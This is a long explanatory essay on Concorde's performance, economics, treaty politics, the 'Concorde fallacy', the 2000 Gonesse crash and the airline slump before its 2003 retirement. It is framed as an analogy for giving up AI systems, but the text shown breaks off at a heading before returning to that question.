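# The retirement of Concorde in 2003, and whether it shows that societies could do without AI they have come to use

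## What was Concorde, and what could it do that no other airliner could?

Concorde was a British and French airliner that carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 to October 2003. Its two operators then retired it, and no airliner has flown as fast since. Some would infer from this that societies could also give up artificial intelligence (AI) systems they have come to use, and accept worse performance. Whether Concorde supports that inference depends on what people gave up in 2003.

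A capability is something a society can do at a given level of performance, in this case crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. A function is the need it serves, in this case crossing the Atlantic at all. In 2003 society lost the capability but kept the function, because ordinary jets kept flying between the same cities, as they had throughout Concorde's career. NPR's *20 years ago, the supersonic passenger jet Concorde flew for the last time* quotes the commentator Lester Reingold, who predicted that supersonic travel would become like travel to the Moon, "a goal achieved, and then long abandoned". The comparison is only half right, because Concorde's passengers could still book a seat on a Boeing 747, while nobody had a slower way of getting to the Moon when the Apollo flights stopped.

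### Speed and its price

Concorde was supersonic, meaning that it could fly faster than sound. It cruised at just over twice the speed of sound (Mach 2), or about 1,350 miles an hour, and as high as 60,000 feet. According to British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde*, a typical flight from London to New York took a little under three and a half hours, compared with about eight on a subsonic jet, so passengers arrived at an earlier local time than they had left. The fastest crossing from New York to London took 2 hours 53 minutes, in February 1996. Simon Calder's *Concorde by numbers* compares this with an extremely fast subsonic flight in January 2026, which took 5 hours 40 minutes.

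Concorde flew supersonically for most of an ocean crossing, day after day, with up to a hundred passengers. The American SR-71 spy plane could cruise faster, at Mach 3, but most fighters that reached Mach 2 could not stay there for long. In training, a fighter such as the F-16 flies supersonically for between 20 seconds and two minutes at a time, according to the US Department of Defense Noise Working Group's *Sonic Boom* (2024). Owen (2002) credited the Concorde fleet with more supersonic hours than all the world's air forces put together, in *Concorde*, the edited record of a 1998 seminar with the people who had built, financed and flown the aircraft.

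Four Olympus 593 engines powered Concorde. They used reheat (afterburning), which burns extra fuel in the hot exhaust for more thrust, at take-off and to accelerate through the speed of sound, but not at cruising speed. During the cruise, the air intakes and exhaust nozzles generated 92 per cent of the thrust, whereas at take-off the engine itself generated just over 80 per cent. Owen thought that getting intake, engine and nozzle to work together at every speed was probably the hardest part of the development. The Soviet Union's rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, needed reheat throughout its cruise, had about half Concorde's range, and carried passengers only from November 1977 until a crash in May 1978.

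At Concorde's speed, friction with the air heated its skin to around 100°C and stretched the fuselage by several inches in flight. Flying that fast also took a lot of fuel and left little capacity for passengers. A fully loaded Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds, of which half was fuel and only 25,000 pounds, or 6 per cent, was payload. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Concorde Begins Service*, the cabin held 100 seats, while a Boeing 747 had nearly 400. By Calder's figures, Concorde flew 48 miles per ton of fuel and a modern Airbus A350 flies close to 200 with three times as many people on board, so Concorde used roughly twelve times as much fuel for each passenger.

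Concorde's range was also limited. It could reach New York from London or Paris, but not from Frankfurt. On the 4,196-mile flight to Barbados, British Airways generally left 20 seats unsold to save weight, and the aircraft still sometimes had to stop for fuel.

### The sonic boom

An aircraft makes pressure waves in the air, much as a boat makes waves in water. Below the speed of sound, the waves travel ahead of the aircraft and spread out. Above it, the aircraft overtakes its own waves, and they merge into a shock wave that trails behind in a cone. Where the cone meets the ground, people hear a sonic boom, a sudden crack like the start of a thunderclap.

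An aircraft makes a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it "breaks the sound barrier", as people often imagine. The cone of shock waves travels with the aircraft, and everyone under the path hears the boom in turn. NASA's *Sonic Booms* (2003) puts the width of the affected strip at about one mile for every 1,000 feet of altitude. At Concorde's cruising height, the strip was more than 50 miles wide, and it ran the whole supersonic length of the route.

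NASA put the strength of Concorde's sonic boom at 1.94 pounds per square foot, less than a thousandth of normal air pressure. A person riding a lift down two or three floors goes through a similar change in pressure, but the boom startles people because the change comes all at once.

Before Concorde flew, American researchers tested how the public would react to sonic booms. In 1964 they flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City eight times a day for six months, without the residents' informed consent. They aimed for booms of 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot, a range that includes Concorde's. The Department of Defense Noise Working Group counts 15,116 formal complaints and 4,629 claims for damage. A survey taken during the flights concluded that most of the public could learn to accept booms of that strength. But annoyance rose during the test, and by the end it ranged from 25 to 76 per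 cent, depending on the group of residents.

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over its land in 1973, and Concorde's backers had to negotiate with other countries one by one. Edmund Dell, Britain's trade secretary in the late 1970s, told the seminar about an approach to India, where a convenient route would have exposed 25 million people to the sonic boom. The Indian government replied that it would think seriously about the idea if Britain let Concorde fly supersonically over the United Kingdom. Dell did not expect any British government to consider this. Australia allowed a trial of seven flights between Melbourne and Singapore. In practice, Concorde was supersonic only over the sea. Over land it flew subsonically, with fewer seats than its competitors and a much larger fuel bill.

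### Twenty aircraft and one lasting route

The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, after a development programme that cost about ten times its first estimate. Six were development aircraft, and the other 14 went to British Airways and Air France, seven each. An early forecast cited by Calder had put the market at 350. In 1962 the British cabinet heard a more careful estimate of "substantially less than 170". By 1967 sixteen airlines had taken 74 "options", but these were only places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, the head of the British manufacturer, called them phoney orders. Pan American gave up its places in January 1973, and the other big airlines soon followed. Derek John, who ran the British marketing effort, still believed in 1998 that he could have sold 50 or 60.

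Concorde's small fleet made each aircraft more expensive to support. A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and the certificate's holder must keep supporting the design for the aircraft to stay airworthy. Boeing has sold about 12,300 737s, so the cost of this support is minor per aircraft, but Concorde's was spread over only 14.

The airlines then had to find routes for Concorde. On 21 January 1976, British Airways began flying it from London to Bahrain, and Air France from Paris to Rio de Janeiro by way of Dakar. British Airways meant Bahrain to be the first leg of a route to Australia, and Gordon Davidson, the airline's Concorde director at the time, admitted that "there was nowhere else to go". Air France added Caracas in April 1976. Both airlines began flying to Washington in May, after the US transportation secretary agreed to a trial.

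British Airways and Singapore Airlines jointly extended the Bahrain route to Singapore in December 1977, but Malaysia stopped the service after three return flights. Dell recalled that Mahathir Mohamad, then a Malaysian minister, had wanted extra landing slots at Heathrow in exchange for the use of the airspace. The service resumed in 1979 on a longer path and ended in 1980. Air France flew on from the United States to Mexico City from 1978 to 1982, slowing down to cross Florida and accelerating again over the Gulf of Mexico. The last flights on that route were almost empty. The Texan airline Braniff tried Concorde between Washington and Dallas, flying entirely below the speed of sound. It typically filled fewer than half the seats and ended the service in 1980.

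Air France had dropped Rio, Caracas and Washington by the end of 1982. British Airways kept flying to Washington until 1994, for some years with an extension to Miami. The only routes that lasted were New York and British Airways' profitable seasonal service to Barbados.

The authority that ran New York's Kennedy Airport banned Concorde because of its noise at take-off and landing, a separate complaint from the sonic boom. The airlines won access in court in October 1977 and started regular services that November. Henri Perrier, a French engineer who worked on the campaign for access, was sure that Concorde would not still have been flying in 1998 if the airlines had lost. The route suited Concorde well because it was mostly over open sea, was within the aircraft's range, and had many people in a hurry at both ends. In August 1978 a member of Parliament said the London flights were 80 to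 90 per cent full, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates. Airlines call the share of seats filled by paying passengers the load factor.

That success did not extend to the rest of the network. British Airways counts just under 50,000 Concorde flights and more than 2.5 million supersonic passengers, or about 50 passengers a flight. The New York flights were much fuller on average, though the total may include some flights that were never meant to be full.

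### Who flew, and what they paid

Most passengers travelled on business. Travel Weekly's *Did You Know* describes them as about 80 per cent male, with managing directors and senior managers making up 43 per cent of the men. Film stars and musicians got more attention. In July 1985, Phil Collins played the Live Aid concert in London, crossed the Atlantic on Concorde, and played the Philadelphia concert the same day. Charters carried a wider public, including on Christmas Day lunch flights that took off and landed at the same airport.

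Concorde fares were initially set at the first-class fare plus 20 per cent, by agreement with the airlines' international association, according to Heritage Concorde, a site on the aircraft's history. That made London to Bahrain £356 one way. London to Washington cost £352, according to the launch announcement reproduced in London Air Travel's *Supersonic Washington*. *Big range of fares across Atlantic*, a newspaper survey in Papers Past, found that by 1980 the London–New York fare was £1,293 on Concorde, while a single standby seat on an ordinary jet could be bought for £75.

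Even so, British Airways lost £30.5 million on Concorde between January 1976 and March 1979, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1980). Much of this was depreciation, a yearly charge for the purchase price that Davidson remembered as £16.4 million a year. In 1979 the government wrote off the purchase price. An airline normally has to earn back the cost of an aircraft before a better model makes it obsolete, but John McEnery, the civil servant then in charge of the project, saw that no better supersonic airliner was coming. British Airways could therefore stop trying to keep its Concordes busy and fly them only where they made the most money. Over their service lives they averaged 2.33 hours in the air a day, while Calder found a 27-year-old Boeing 777 in the same airline's fleet that had averaged 12.7.

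In 1982 the airline handed its Concorde operation to a separate division under two Concorde pilots, Brian Walpole and Jock Lowe. Tickets then cost about 25 per cent more than first class. Lowe told the seminar that the division asked passengers what they thought the fare was. They did not know, and most guessed too high. Lowe summed up the division's decision as "We will charge them what they think they are paying." Francis Spufford gives a slightly different account in his London Review of Books essay *Love that Bird* (2002), where the people questioned were first-class passengers on ordinary transatlantic flights and the new fare was the average of their guesses. In both versions, the airline had been charging less than its customers expected.

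Walpole said it took two and a half years to turn the losses into a significant profit. Spufford reports that British Airways came to expect an operating surplus of £10.2 million for 1982–83, before it took over the manufacturers' support costs from the government. Fares kept climbing. The Independent reported that by the late 1990s they were close to £1 a mile and had risen 15 per cent in a year without putting customers off. Shortly before Concorde was grounded, a return ticket between London and New York cost £9,179.

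## Why was Concorde not given up sooner?

British ministers spent almost twenty years looking for a way to stop Concorde before it made a profit. Sir Philip Jones, who directed the project for the British government in the early 1970s, told the seminar edited by Owen that ministers considered cancellation every three to six months between 1964 and 1974. He thought they would have withdrawn if they could have. The treaty with France held them back at first. When the treaty became less of an obstacle, concerns about jobs and relations with France kept the project going.

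### A treaty without an exit

The cabinet that approved Concorde had little faith in its economics. In June 1961 Selwyn Lloyd, the chancellor, proposed abandoning it. In November 1962 a committee under R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that normal expectations of an economic return could not justify the project. The state airline BOAC, later part of British Airways, would have preferred not to commit itself, and the manufacturers wanted the government to pay Britain's whole share of the development costs. Sir Peter Baldwin, then in the cabinet secretariat, recalled Butler predicting that ministers would approve the project and regret it. By Baldwin's account, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by refusing to let France's president, Charles de Gaulle, build the aircraft alone.

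Britain was also trying to join the European Economic Community (EEC), and a joint aircraft looked like proof of good faith. The commitment grew quickly. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft, and the treaty the two governments signed on 29 November also covered production. De Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry to the EEC two months later.

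The treaty contains no penalty for cancellation, although many accounts say it imposed heavy ones. The seven short articles of the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) commit the two countries to share the work, spending and proceeds equally, and make no provision for leaving. A minister confirmed in 1973 that there was no break clause, and another told Parliament in 1974 that the treaty had no terms for one partner continuing alone (Hansard, 1973, 1974). A government that withdrew would therefore owe no fixed sum, but it would risk a case at the International Court of Justice, which could award damages.

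The people involved gave several reasons for the missing clause. Aubrey Jones, who as minister of supply suggested a joint aircraft to the French in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought an international project would be harder for it to cancel. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, told Christopher Benjamin, an official in his office, that nobody could start something so big with the French on the assumption that it would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British had expected the French to back out and wanted to prevent it. In each account, British ministers meant to make the project hard to leave.

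### The attempt to withdraw in 1964

The Conservative cabinet reviewed Concorde in June 1964 and decided that withdrawal was not politically practicable at that time. Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in October, inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and responded by trying to cancel several costly prestige projects (Johnman and Lynch, 2002, *A Treaty too Far?*). Within ten days of taking office, it announced that it had told France it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently.

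Roy Jenkins, the new minister of aviation, learned of this the day before the cabinet took the decision. He argued that Britain should consult France before announcing it, but he lost and had to go to Paris to defend the decision. According to *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), a post on the British government's history blog, France responded by withdrawing all diplomatic communication with London. Jenkins remembered a milder reception, with the French more sorrowful than angry, though they kept the threat of legal action in reserve.

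The government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose in The Hague and might have to pay about £200 million, a figure Denza had researched. She explained that the precedents required Britain to compensate France for its losses, so France would finish the aircraft and take all the credit while Britain still paid half the bill. The likely damages also rose with the cost of the aircraft, so overruns made both leaving and staying more expensive.

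Jenkins also expected opponents to bring up the wasted £200 million in every later argument about public spending. The government was about to cancel three military aircraft, and he thought losing Concorde in the same six months would be too much for the industry. In January 1965 he told Parliament that Britain would stand by the treaty.

France might not have gone to court. Jenkins later received strong hints, which he could not verify, that the French would have given in if Britain had held out a little longer. M. J. Michell, a civil servant who later worked on Concorde, gathered that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose. But Handel Davies, who was close to the French officials at the time, had no doubt that they intended to sue. Jenkins concluded that a confidential approach could almost certainly have ended the project, and that his government's clumsiness had saved it.

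### Rising costs and vanishing customers

In November 1962 ministers expected development to cost Britain and France £150–170 million. Accounts of Concorde often give a starting figure of £70 million, which is close to Britain's half. By July 1967 the estimate had risen to £550–600 million. Figures for the whole programme by 1976 range from £1.5 billion to £2.1 billion. Owen puts it at over £1.7 billion, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million. Inflation and the devaluation of the pound account for part of the increase.

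Much of the rest came from redesign. Nick Gardner, who prepared the government's cost estimates, gave the example of a wheel. The aircraft had become heavier, so it needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The engineers added a bulge, which increased drag. The aircraft then needed more fuel and a heavier structure, and so an even bigger wheel. This kind of weight growth forced them to redesign the whole aircraft at least twice. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British manufacturer, forecast the final weight and costs fairly well, but his managing director told him to tear the paper up.

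Ministers knew the economics were bad. In June 1966 the cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, advised Wilson that the economic case for withdrawal was "stronger than ever". Britain faced £250 million in development costs and could expect to recover at most £35 million. But Trend also thought that, in practice, Britain could leave only if France agreed.

In January 1968 the British cabinet considered cancelling Concorde. This would save about £200 million, but Britain might owe France as much as £200 million in damages and would owe British firms about £50 million in cancellation charges. Some ministers still wanted to leave the project, because the savings would come at once and the damages perhaps three years later. The cabinet decided to stay for the time being and look for a lawful way out.

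Tony Benn, the minister of technology, proposed agreeing with France on a minimum number of firm orders, so that Britain could leave in 1969 if the airlines did not place them. Later in 1968 he and his French counterpart agreed terms for deciding whether circumstances had changed fundamentally, which could release both countries from the treaty. In May 1974 he was still refusing to publish the terms, telling Parliament that the exchange was confidential (Hansard (1974)). When the cabinet papers became public, Kossoff (1999), in *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, reported that ministers had been desperate to get out. The headline is unfair to Benn, since the minutes record him opposing immediate cancellation. He represented a constituency in Bristol, where the British half of the aircraft was built.

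The legal risk then began to fall. In March 1969, a month before the first British test flight, the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" from withdrawal at fifty-fifty. Benn advised his colleagues to postpone the decision until the end of the year.

When Pan American and the other big airlines pulled out in early 1973, Britain gained a much better legal argument for leaving the treaty. By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had found that the market had virtually disappeared, and that this was a fundamental change of circumstances. Denza recalled that the lawyers now thought Britain could leave without losing in court, but Ken Binning, who was running the project for the government, remembered that officials still thought the risk of damages was high. Edward Heath's Conservative government concluded that it should cancel Concorde if France would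 agree, but it lost power in March 1974.

Benn returned to office and published the figures. In July Wilson met the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. By Binning's account, they took 15 minutes to agree to finish only 16 production aircraft, 14 for the airlines and two for testing. Denza attributed the decision to politics and prestige, not law. The French engineer Henri Perrier thought more than 90 per cent of French people opposed cancellation. In Britain, Benn addressed a mass meeting of perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 aircraft workers, where someone passed him a note reminding him that his job depended on them.

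The two governments had thus given up on Concorde as a commercial product 18 months before it carried a paying passenger, but they kept funding the aircraft they had already authorised.

### Does the "Concorde fallacy" describe Concorde?

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Economists consider it a mistake to continue with something because of sunk costs, since only the future costs and benefits can still change. Biologists call this mistake the Concorde fallacy.

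The idea entered biology through a dispute about animal parents. Robert Trivers had argued that the parent that had invested less in its offspring would be more tempted to desert. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in *Parental investment, mate desertion and a fallacy* (1976) that past investment should not matter in itself. A parent does better by comparing the further investment these offspring need with what it could gain elsewhere. They compared deciding on the basis of past investment to a government's reluctance to abandon a supersonic airliner after spending heavily on it.

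Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton's review, *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects* (1999), found no unambiguous case of the sunk cost fallacy in animals, and evidence that young children were less prone to it than adults. Their explanation was that adults learn a sensible rule against waste and then misapply it. Later experiments challenge the claim about animals. In work by Sweis and colleagues (2018), cited in *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, mice and rats, like humans, were sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward.

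The British cabinet's calculation in 1968 was not an example of the sunk cost fallacy, because it left out the money already spent. Ministers compared £200 million of future savings with up to £250 million of future payments. Britain would have owed damages because it had signed the treaty, but it could still avoid them by staying in. Trend's advice in 1966 also left out past spending. His reasons to continue were technology, the aircraft industry, the law and relations with Europe.

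The legal argument depended on how likely Britain was to lose. If ministers in January 1968 had used the attorney general's later odds of fifty-fifty, the expected damages would have fallen to £100 million and the total cost of leaving to £150 million, which was less than the savings. By the time they had those odds, they had spent another year's money, so leaving would have saved less.

The diplomatic and industrial reasons were real, but not necessarily good. Trend pointed out in 1967 that staying in the project had not softened French opposition to Britain's joining the EEC. Butler's committee had found in 1962 that the aircraft industry could survive without Concorde, at least in the short term. Michell believed that Concorde was also why Britain was not a government partner in Airbus, the European airliner programme, for ten years from 1969. The economist David Henderson counted Concorde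 as one of the two errors in his 1977 assessment, *Two British Errors*. But a project can be an error from the start without sunk costs being the reason it continues.

The label "Concorde fallacy" fits the 1974 decision better. There was no longer a market for the aircraft and the lawyers saw a way to withdraw, yet the British and French leaders chose to honour what their predecessors had begun. But they also had thousands of jobs to consider, and it is hard to tell whether they wanted to justify past spending or to avoid a row with the unions and each other.

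### From ministers to an airline

After Concorde entered service, the British government kept paying the manufacturers to support it. In 1979 the government wrote off the purchase price of British Airways' Concordes and claimed 80 per cent of any future surplus. British Airways therefore had little to gain from running Concorde well, and taxpayers covered much of the cost if the airline ran it badly.

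In April 1981 a House of Commons committee reported that the Concorde project "had acquired a life of its own and was out of control", and it repeated its criticism the following February. British and French ministers discussed Concorde's future in October 1981. One large expense was about to end, because engineers at Farnborough had collected enough data to shut down the test rig that heated and loaded a complete airframe to imitate years of flights. The British government still wanted to stop paying its other Concorde costs.

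The British government asked British Airways to take over the support costs and buy the stock of spare parts. Brian Walpole, who ran the airline's Concorde division, thought Concorde was never closer to being stopped than during these negotiations, between 1982 and 1984. He believed the airline came within about a month of refusing. A source in government told him that officials had expected it to refuse. Walpole thought that if it had, Air France might have stopped flying Concorde too.

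British Airways accepted in March 1984. It paid £16.5 million, took on the support costs and no longer had to hand over 80 per cent of the surplus. Some accounts add the first year's profits to the price. Owen says the £16.5 million was for the spares, while Jock Lowe, Walpole's colleague, said it was for the aircraft. The support costs mattered more in the long run, since Lowe put them at well over £10 million in the first year alone.

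In 1964 British ministers could not safely abandon Concorde without France's agreement, and taxpayers paid when they did not get it. In 1987 British Airways was privatised, and Air France, though still under state control, took over the support costs of its Concordes from the French government. By 2003 British Airways could retire its Concordes without a minister's permission, and if it kept them flying, it would have to pay the manufacturers' rising bills itself.

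## What did the 2000 crash and the slump after 2001 do to the service?

Concorde had carried passengers for 24 years before its first fatal accident, in July 2000. The crash kept the aircraft out of service for over a year, but both airlines paid to repair their fleets and started flying again. By then, far fewer people were buying expensive tickets.

### The crash at Gonesse

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde took off from Paris for New York on a charter flight, with 100 passengers and a crew of nine. *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse (95)*, the final report by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, published in January 2002, traces the crash to a metal strip on the runway, about 44 centimetres long. It had fallen from a Continental Airlines DC-10 that took off five minutes earlier. Continental had fitted the strip to an engine cover in Houston 16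 days before the crash. The engine's manufacturer specified stainless steel, but the strip was titanium, and its mounting had 37 drilled holes instead of the 12 needed.

Concorde was moving at about 175 knots (200 miles an hour) when a tyre on its left landing gear ran over the strip and burst. Six seconds earlier, the plane had passed the speed beyond which the crew could not safely stop. A piece of rubber weighing about 4.5 kilograms probably hit the underside of the wing, where the fuel tank's skin was only a millimetre or two thick.

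Investigators found a piece of the tank's skin on the runway, 32 centimetres square. It showed no sign of an impact, and something had pushed it out from the inside. They concluded that the rubber had hit the tank in a different place and bent the skin inwards. Because the tank was almost full and liquids hardly compress, the fuel then pushed a neighbouring section outwards until it tore. Nobody had seen this happen on a civil aircraft before. The BEA calculated that the rubber must have been travelling at about 140 metres a second. Its test equipment could reach only 106, and the tests did not reproduce the rupture.

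The leaking fuel caught fire within about a second. Engine 2, the inner engine on the left, sucked in hot gas and lost nearly all its thrust, and engine 1 beside it lost some. As the aircraft swung left, the captain began to lift the nose at 15 knots below the planned speed. The fire alarm sounded and the crew shut down engine 2. They then found that the landing gear would not retract.

Concorde needed 205 knots to hold its height on three engines with its wheels down, and this one was flying at about 200. It stayed about 200 feet up for around a minute. Then engine 1 failed, and the aircraft rolled to the left and crashed onto a hotel in Gonesse. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

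The BEA did not think the crew could have saved the aircraft. In a simulated aborted takeoff, Concorde left the runway at high speed, and with the wing already burning it would probably have burst into flames. Once in the air, the aircraft would have crashed even with all four engines working, because the fire was destroying the wing and the flight controls.

### Earlier tyre failures

Concorde had no flaps to provide extra lift at low speed, so it had to take off faster than other airliners, which strained its tyres. The BEA counted 57 burst or deflated tyres since 1976, 30 at Air France and 27 at British Airways. Twelve of these failures damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and six led to a punctured tank. Between 1995 and 2000 Concorde had one tyre failure for every 3,000 flights, compared with around one in 100,000 for a long-haul Airbus A340, although airlines do not report every case.

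The worst of the earlier failures happened at Washington in June 1979, when two tyres failed as an Air France Concorde took off and fragments of wheel and rubber pierced three tanks. Fuel leaked out at four kilograms a second but did not catch fire, and the crew landed 24 minutes later. The French manufacturer, Aérospatiale, studied the problem and concluded that burst tyres were both more likely and more dangerous than the regulators had assumed when they approved the design. The regulators ordered stronger wheels and tyres, a warning system for low tyre pressure, and an inspection before every take-off. They did not order armour for the underside of the wing, which tests in 1980 had suggested was unnecessary.

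These measures seem to have helped. Tyre failures during take-off fell from 5.4 per 10,000 flights in 1976–81 to 0.6 in 1995–2000, although the later rate is based on a single event. Tanks were still punctured now and then, usually by parts that a burst tyre had knocked loose, but none of these leaks caught fire.

The BEA concluded that nobody could have predicted the crash, even from a close study of the earlier failures. It also thought that Concorde's small fleet made recurring faults harder to deal with. Tyres, engines, hydraulics and escape slides all failed more often than on other airliners, and engineers had little experience to learn from because so few aircraft flew so few hours.

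### Disputed causes and two trials

Some former Concorde crew put more of the blame on Air France. A week before the crash, its mechanics had changed part of the left landing gear and left out a spacer that helped keep the wheels in line. Jean-Marie Chauve, a former Concorde pilot, and Michel Suaud, a former flight engineer, calculated that the missing spacer had slowed the aircraft. They argued that with the spacer in place, Concorde would have taken off before reaching the strip.

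The flight recorder data are strong evidence against this theory. According to the BEA, the aircraft accelerated normally and ran straight until the tyre burst, and its brakes were not unusually hot. The BEA still called the omission a grave error.

The aircraft was also about a tonne over its maximum weight, partly because it had burned less fuel than planned while taxiing. The control tower reported a tailwind of eight knots, which should have lowered the weight limit by almost five tonnes, but the crew did not comment on it. The BEA found that there was almost no wind and that the extra tonne made a negligible difference. It saw these lapses as a sign that the group culture in Air France's Concorde division put completing the flight first.

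British investigators agreed with the French on the fundamental causes of the crash, as Learmount reported in *AAIB disputes procedures in French crash investigation*. Their main complaint was that French judges, who were running a separate criminal inquiry, had kept evidence from them. The French investigators left open whether a spark from damaged wiring or the hot parts of an engine had lit the fuel. The British thought a spark much more likely, because a kerosene flame spreads at no more than six metres a second and would have had to travel forward from the engine against air moving at 90 metres a second.

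In December 2010 a French court convicted Continental and its mechanic John Taylor of involuntary manslaughter. It fined the airline €200,000, according to DW's *Concorde crash* (2010). The court acquitted Taylor's manager and three Frenchmen, including Henri Perrier, the engineer who had helped win Concorde access to New York. Continental called the verdict absurd and said it was meant to shift blame away from Air France and the French authorities.

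The same court did find fault on the French side. According to the law firm HFW's *Concorde Crash*, it ruled that Aérospatiale's staff had not taken the risk of fire seriously enough after the earlier tyre failures. It ordered EADS, which had taken over Aérospatiale, to pay 30 per cent of the victims' civil damages. This can be reconciled with the BEA's view that the crash was unpredictable, because it was easy to see that flying debris, fuel and live wiring were a dangerous combination even though nobody had foreseen how the tank would break.

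An appeal court overturned the manslaughter convictions in November 2012, nine years after Concorde left service. It accepted that the strip had played a crucial role but held that Taylor could never have imagined such a result, according to JURIST's *France court overturns conviction of Continental Airlines in Concorde jet crash* (2012). DW's *Concorde verdict overturned* reported that Continental still had to pay Air France €1 million in civil damages.

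### Repair instead of retirement

Air France grounded its Concordes after the crash. British Airways cancelled its flights that evening, inspected its aircraft, and flew again the next day.

British Airways kept flying Concorde for three weeks after the crash. On 15 August 2000 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority told the airline that it was about to withdraw Concorde's certificate of airworthiness, without which an aircraft may not fly. British Airways called back a Concorde that was preparing to take off from Heathrow and took the passengers off. The next day the French and British investigators formally recommended suspending the certificates, and both countries' regulators agreed at once. The investigators argued that a burst tyre was a simple event that could easily happen again, and that this one had destroyed an aircraft in less than 90 seconds.

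The regulators then required the airlines to make changes. Engineers fitted flexible Kevlar linings in six of the fuel tanks and strengthened the wiring near the main wheels. Michelin supplied a new tyre that was much harder to burst. Crews had to switch off the power to the brake fans at critical moments such as take-off, which removed what the British investigators suspected was the source of the sparks. An aircraft could no longer leave if its tyre-pressure warning system was not working.

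British Airways flew its first modified Concorde in July 2001 and Air France followed in August. On 5 September the two regulators approved the changes and allowed any Concorde with them to carry passengers again.

Both airlines could have retired Concorde during these 13 months. The aircraft were about 25 years old, they had no certificate, and Air France had only five left. British Airways instead carried out safety work reported to have cost £17 million. It also spent £14 million on new cabins while its aircraft were grounded, according to The Times' *BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde* (2003).

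This was a reasonable bet for British Airways. Jock Lowe, who had helped run its Concorde division in the 1980s, put the profit before the crash at about £30 million a year. If the passengers came back, the airline could recover the £31 million in about a year. The grounding may have cost it more than the repairs, since nearly 15 months without Concorde meant about £37 million in lost profit at that rate.

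### A smaller market

On 11 September 2001 British Airways rehearsed Concorde's return to service with its own staff as passengers. The aircraft flew halfway across the Atlantic, turned round, and landed at Heathrow within minutes of the first attack on the World Trade Center. British Airways and Air France resumed flights to New York on 7 November.

Companies were now cutting back on travel, and business travellers made up about 80 per cent of Concorde's passengers, according to analysts cited by Rediff (2003). The American economy had gone into recession in March 2001, six months before the September 11 attacks.

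Air France filled more than 62 per cent of its Concorde seats in 1999 and 2000. After the return to service, it filled 50 per cent on average, and less than 30 per cent in March 2003. These are the best available figures for the airline, and come from the French transport ministry's answer to a deputy's question in August 2003 (the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 20044*).

These percentages understate the decline, because Air France had also cut its New York service from seven flights a week to five. Each aircraft had 100 seats, so the number of passengers carried each week in each direction fell from about 434 to 250, or by 42 per cent. At the March 2003 rate, it would have been fewer than 150.

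Air France's chairman, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, said that the airline was filling only 20 per cent of its Concorde seats in the few weeks after the Iraq war began on 20 March 2003. FlightGlobal quoted him as saying that the figure had been around 50 per cent before that. Accounts of Concorde's last months often cite the 20 per cent figure without limiting it to those few weeks.

The decline had probably started before the war. If flights after 20 March were 20 per cent full and the whole month averaged less than 30, flights earlier in March were at most about 36 per cent full. The Independent reported that Air France said its results had worsened faster from the start of the year.

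British Airways had usually filled about 80 per cent of its Concorde seats before the crash. Mike Bannister, who ran its Concorde flights, told FlightGlobal that the operation had looked good when it restarted, but that "so much has happened since then". By April 2003, he said, take-up of premium fares was down 37 per cent. If Concorde had lost passengers at the same rate, a flight that used to carry 80 people would have carried about 50.

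For an aircraft like Concorde, empty seats were especially expensive. It needed nearly as much fuel and just as many pilots for 20 passengers as for 80. At the return fare of £9,179, a one-way trip brought in about £4,590 per passenger, so a flight between London and New York would have earned roughly the following if everyone had paid in full:

| Seats filled | Revenue per flight | Change from 80 seats |
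|---|---|---|
| 80 | £367,000 | – |
| 50 | £229,000 | 38% less |
| 20 | £92,000 | 75% less |

The actual revenue was lower, since some passengers paid less than the full fare.

Air France needed roughly 9 to 15 more passengers on each Concorde flight to cover its losses, if they paid the London fare, which was worth about €6,600 each way. The airline expected to avoid an operating loss of €30–50 million a year by retiring Concorde, according to SpaceDaily. It flew five return trips a week, or 520 flights a year, so it was losing between €58,000 and €96,000 on each.

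Air France would therefore have broken even at about 60 to 65 passengers a flight, close to the number it carried before the crash. This fits Spinetta's statement that Concorde was profitable until 2000. The calculation is approximate because the Paris fare may have been different and the loss may cover months when the aircraft was emptier than average.

### Did first class replace Concorde?

Some people suspect that the slump was not the real reason for the retirement. They think the airlines found out during the grounding that Concorde's regular customers would pay almost as much to fly first class on an ordinary jet, which was far cheaper to run.

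The fares make this plausible. In 1996 British Airways charged £4,772 on Concorde and £4,314 in subsonic first class. A passenger who would otherwise have flown first class with the airline therefore brought in only £458 more by taking Concorde. Fifty such passengers would have brought in an extra £22,900, far too little to pay for a supersonic flight. But this argument holds only if first class had empty seats for them and they did not switch to another airline.

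The airlines' behaviour gives the theory little support. British Airways bought new Concorde cabins in the months when it was supposedly learning it could do without the aircraft. In a 2003 statement carried by Asia Travel Tips, it blamed a worldwide fall in demand for "all forms of premium travel". If that was true, first class was losing customers too. An airline might not admit to steering its best customers towards a more profitable cabin, but Bannister's figure also points to a general decline.

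Settling the question would require data on what Concorde's regular passengers bought between August 2000 and November 2001, and what each kind of flight cost. SpaceDaily noted that neither airline had published a full breakdown of Concorde's costs and revenue. The theory may explain why British Airways did not fight harder to keep Concorde in 2003, but there is no good evidence that the effect it describes caused the retirement.

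### The crash, the attacks and the downturn

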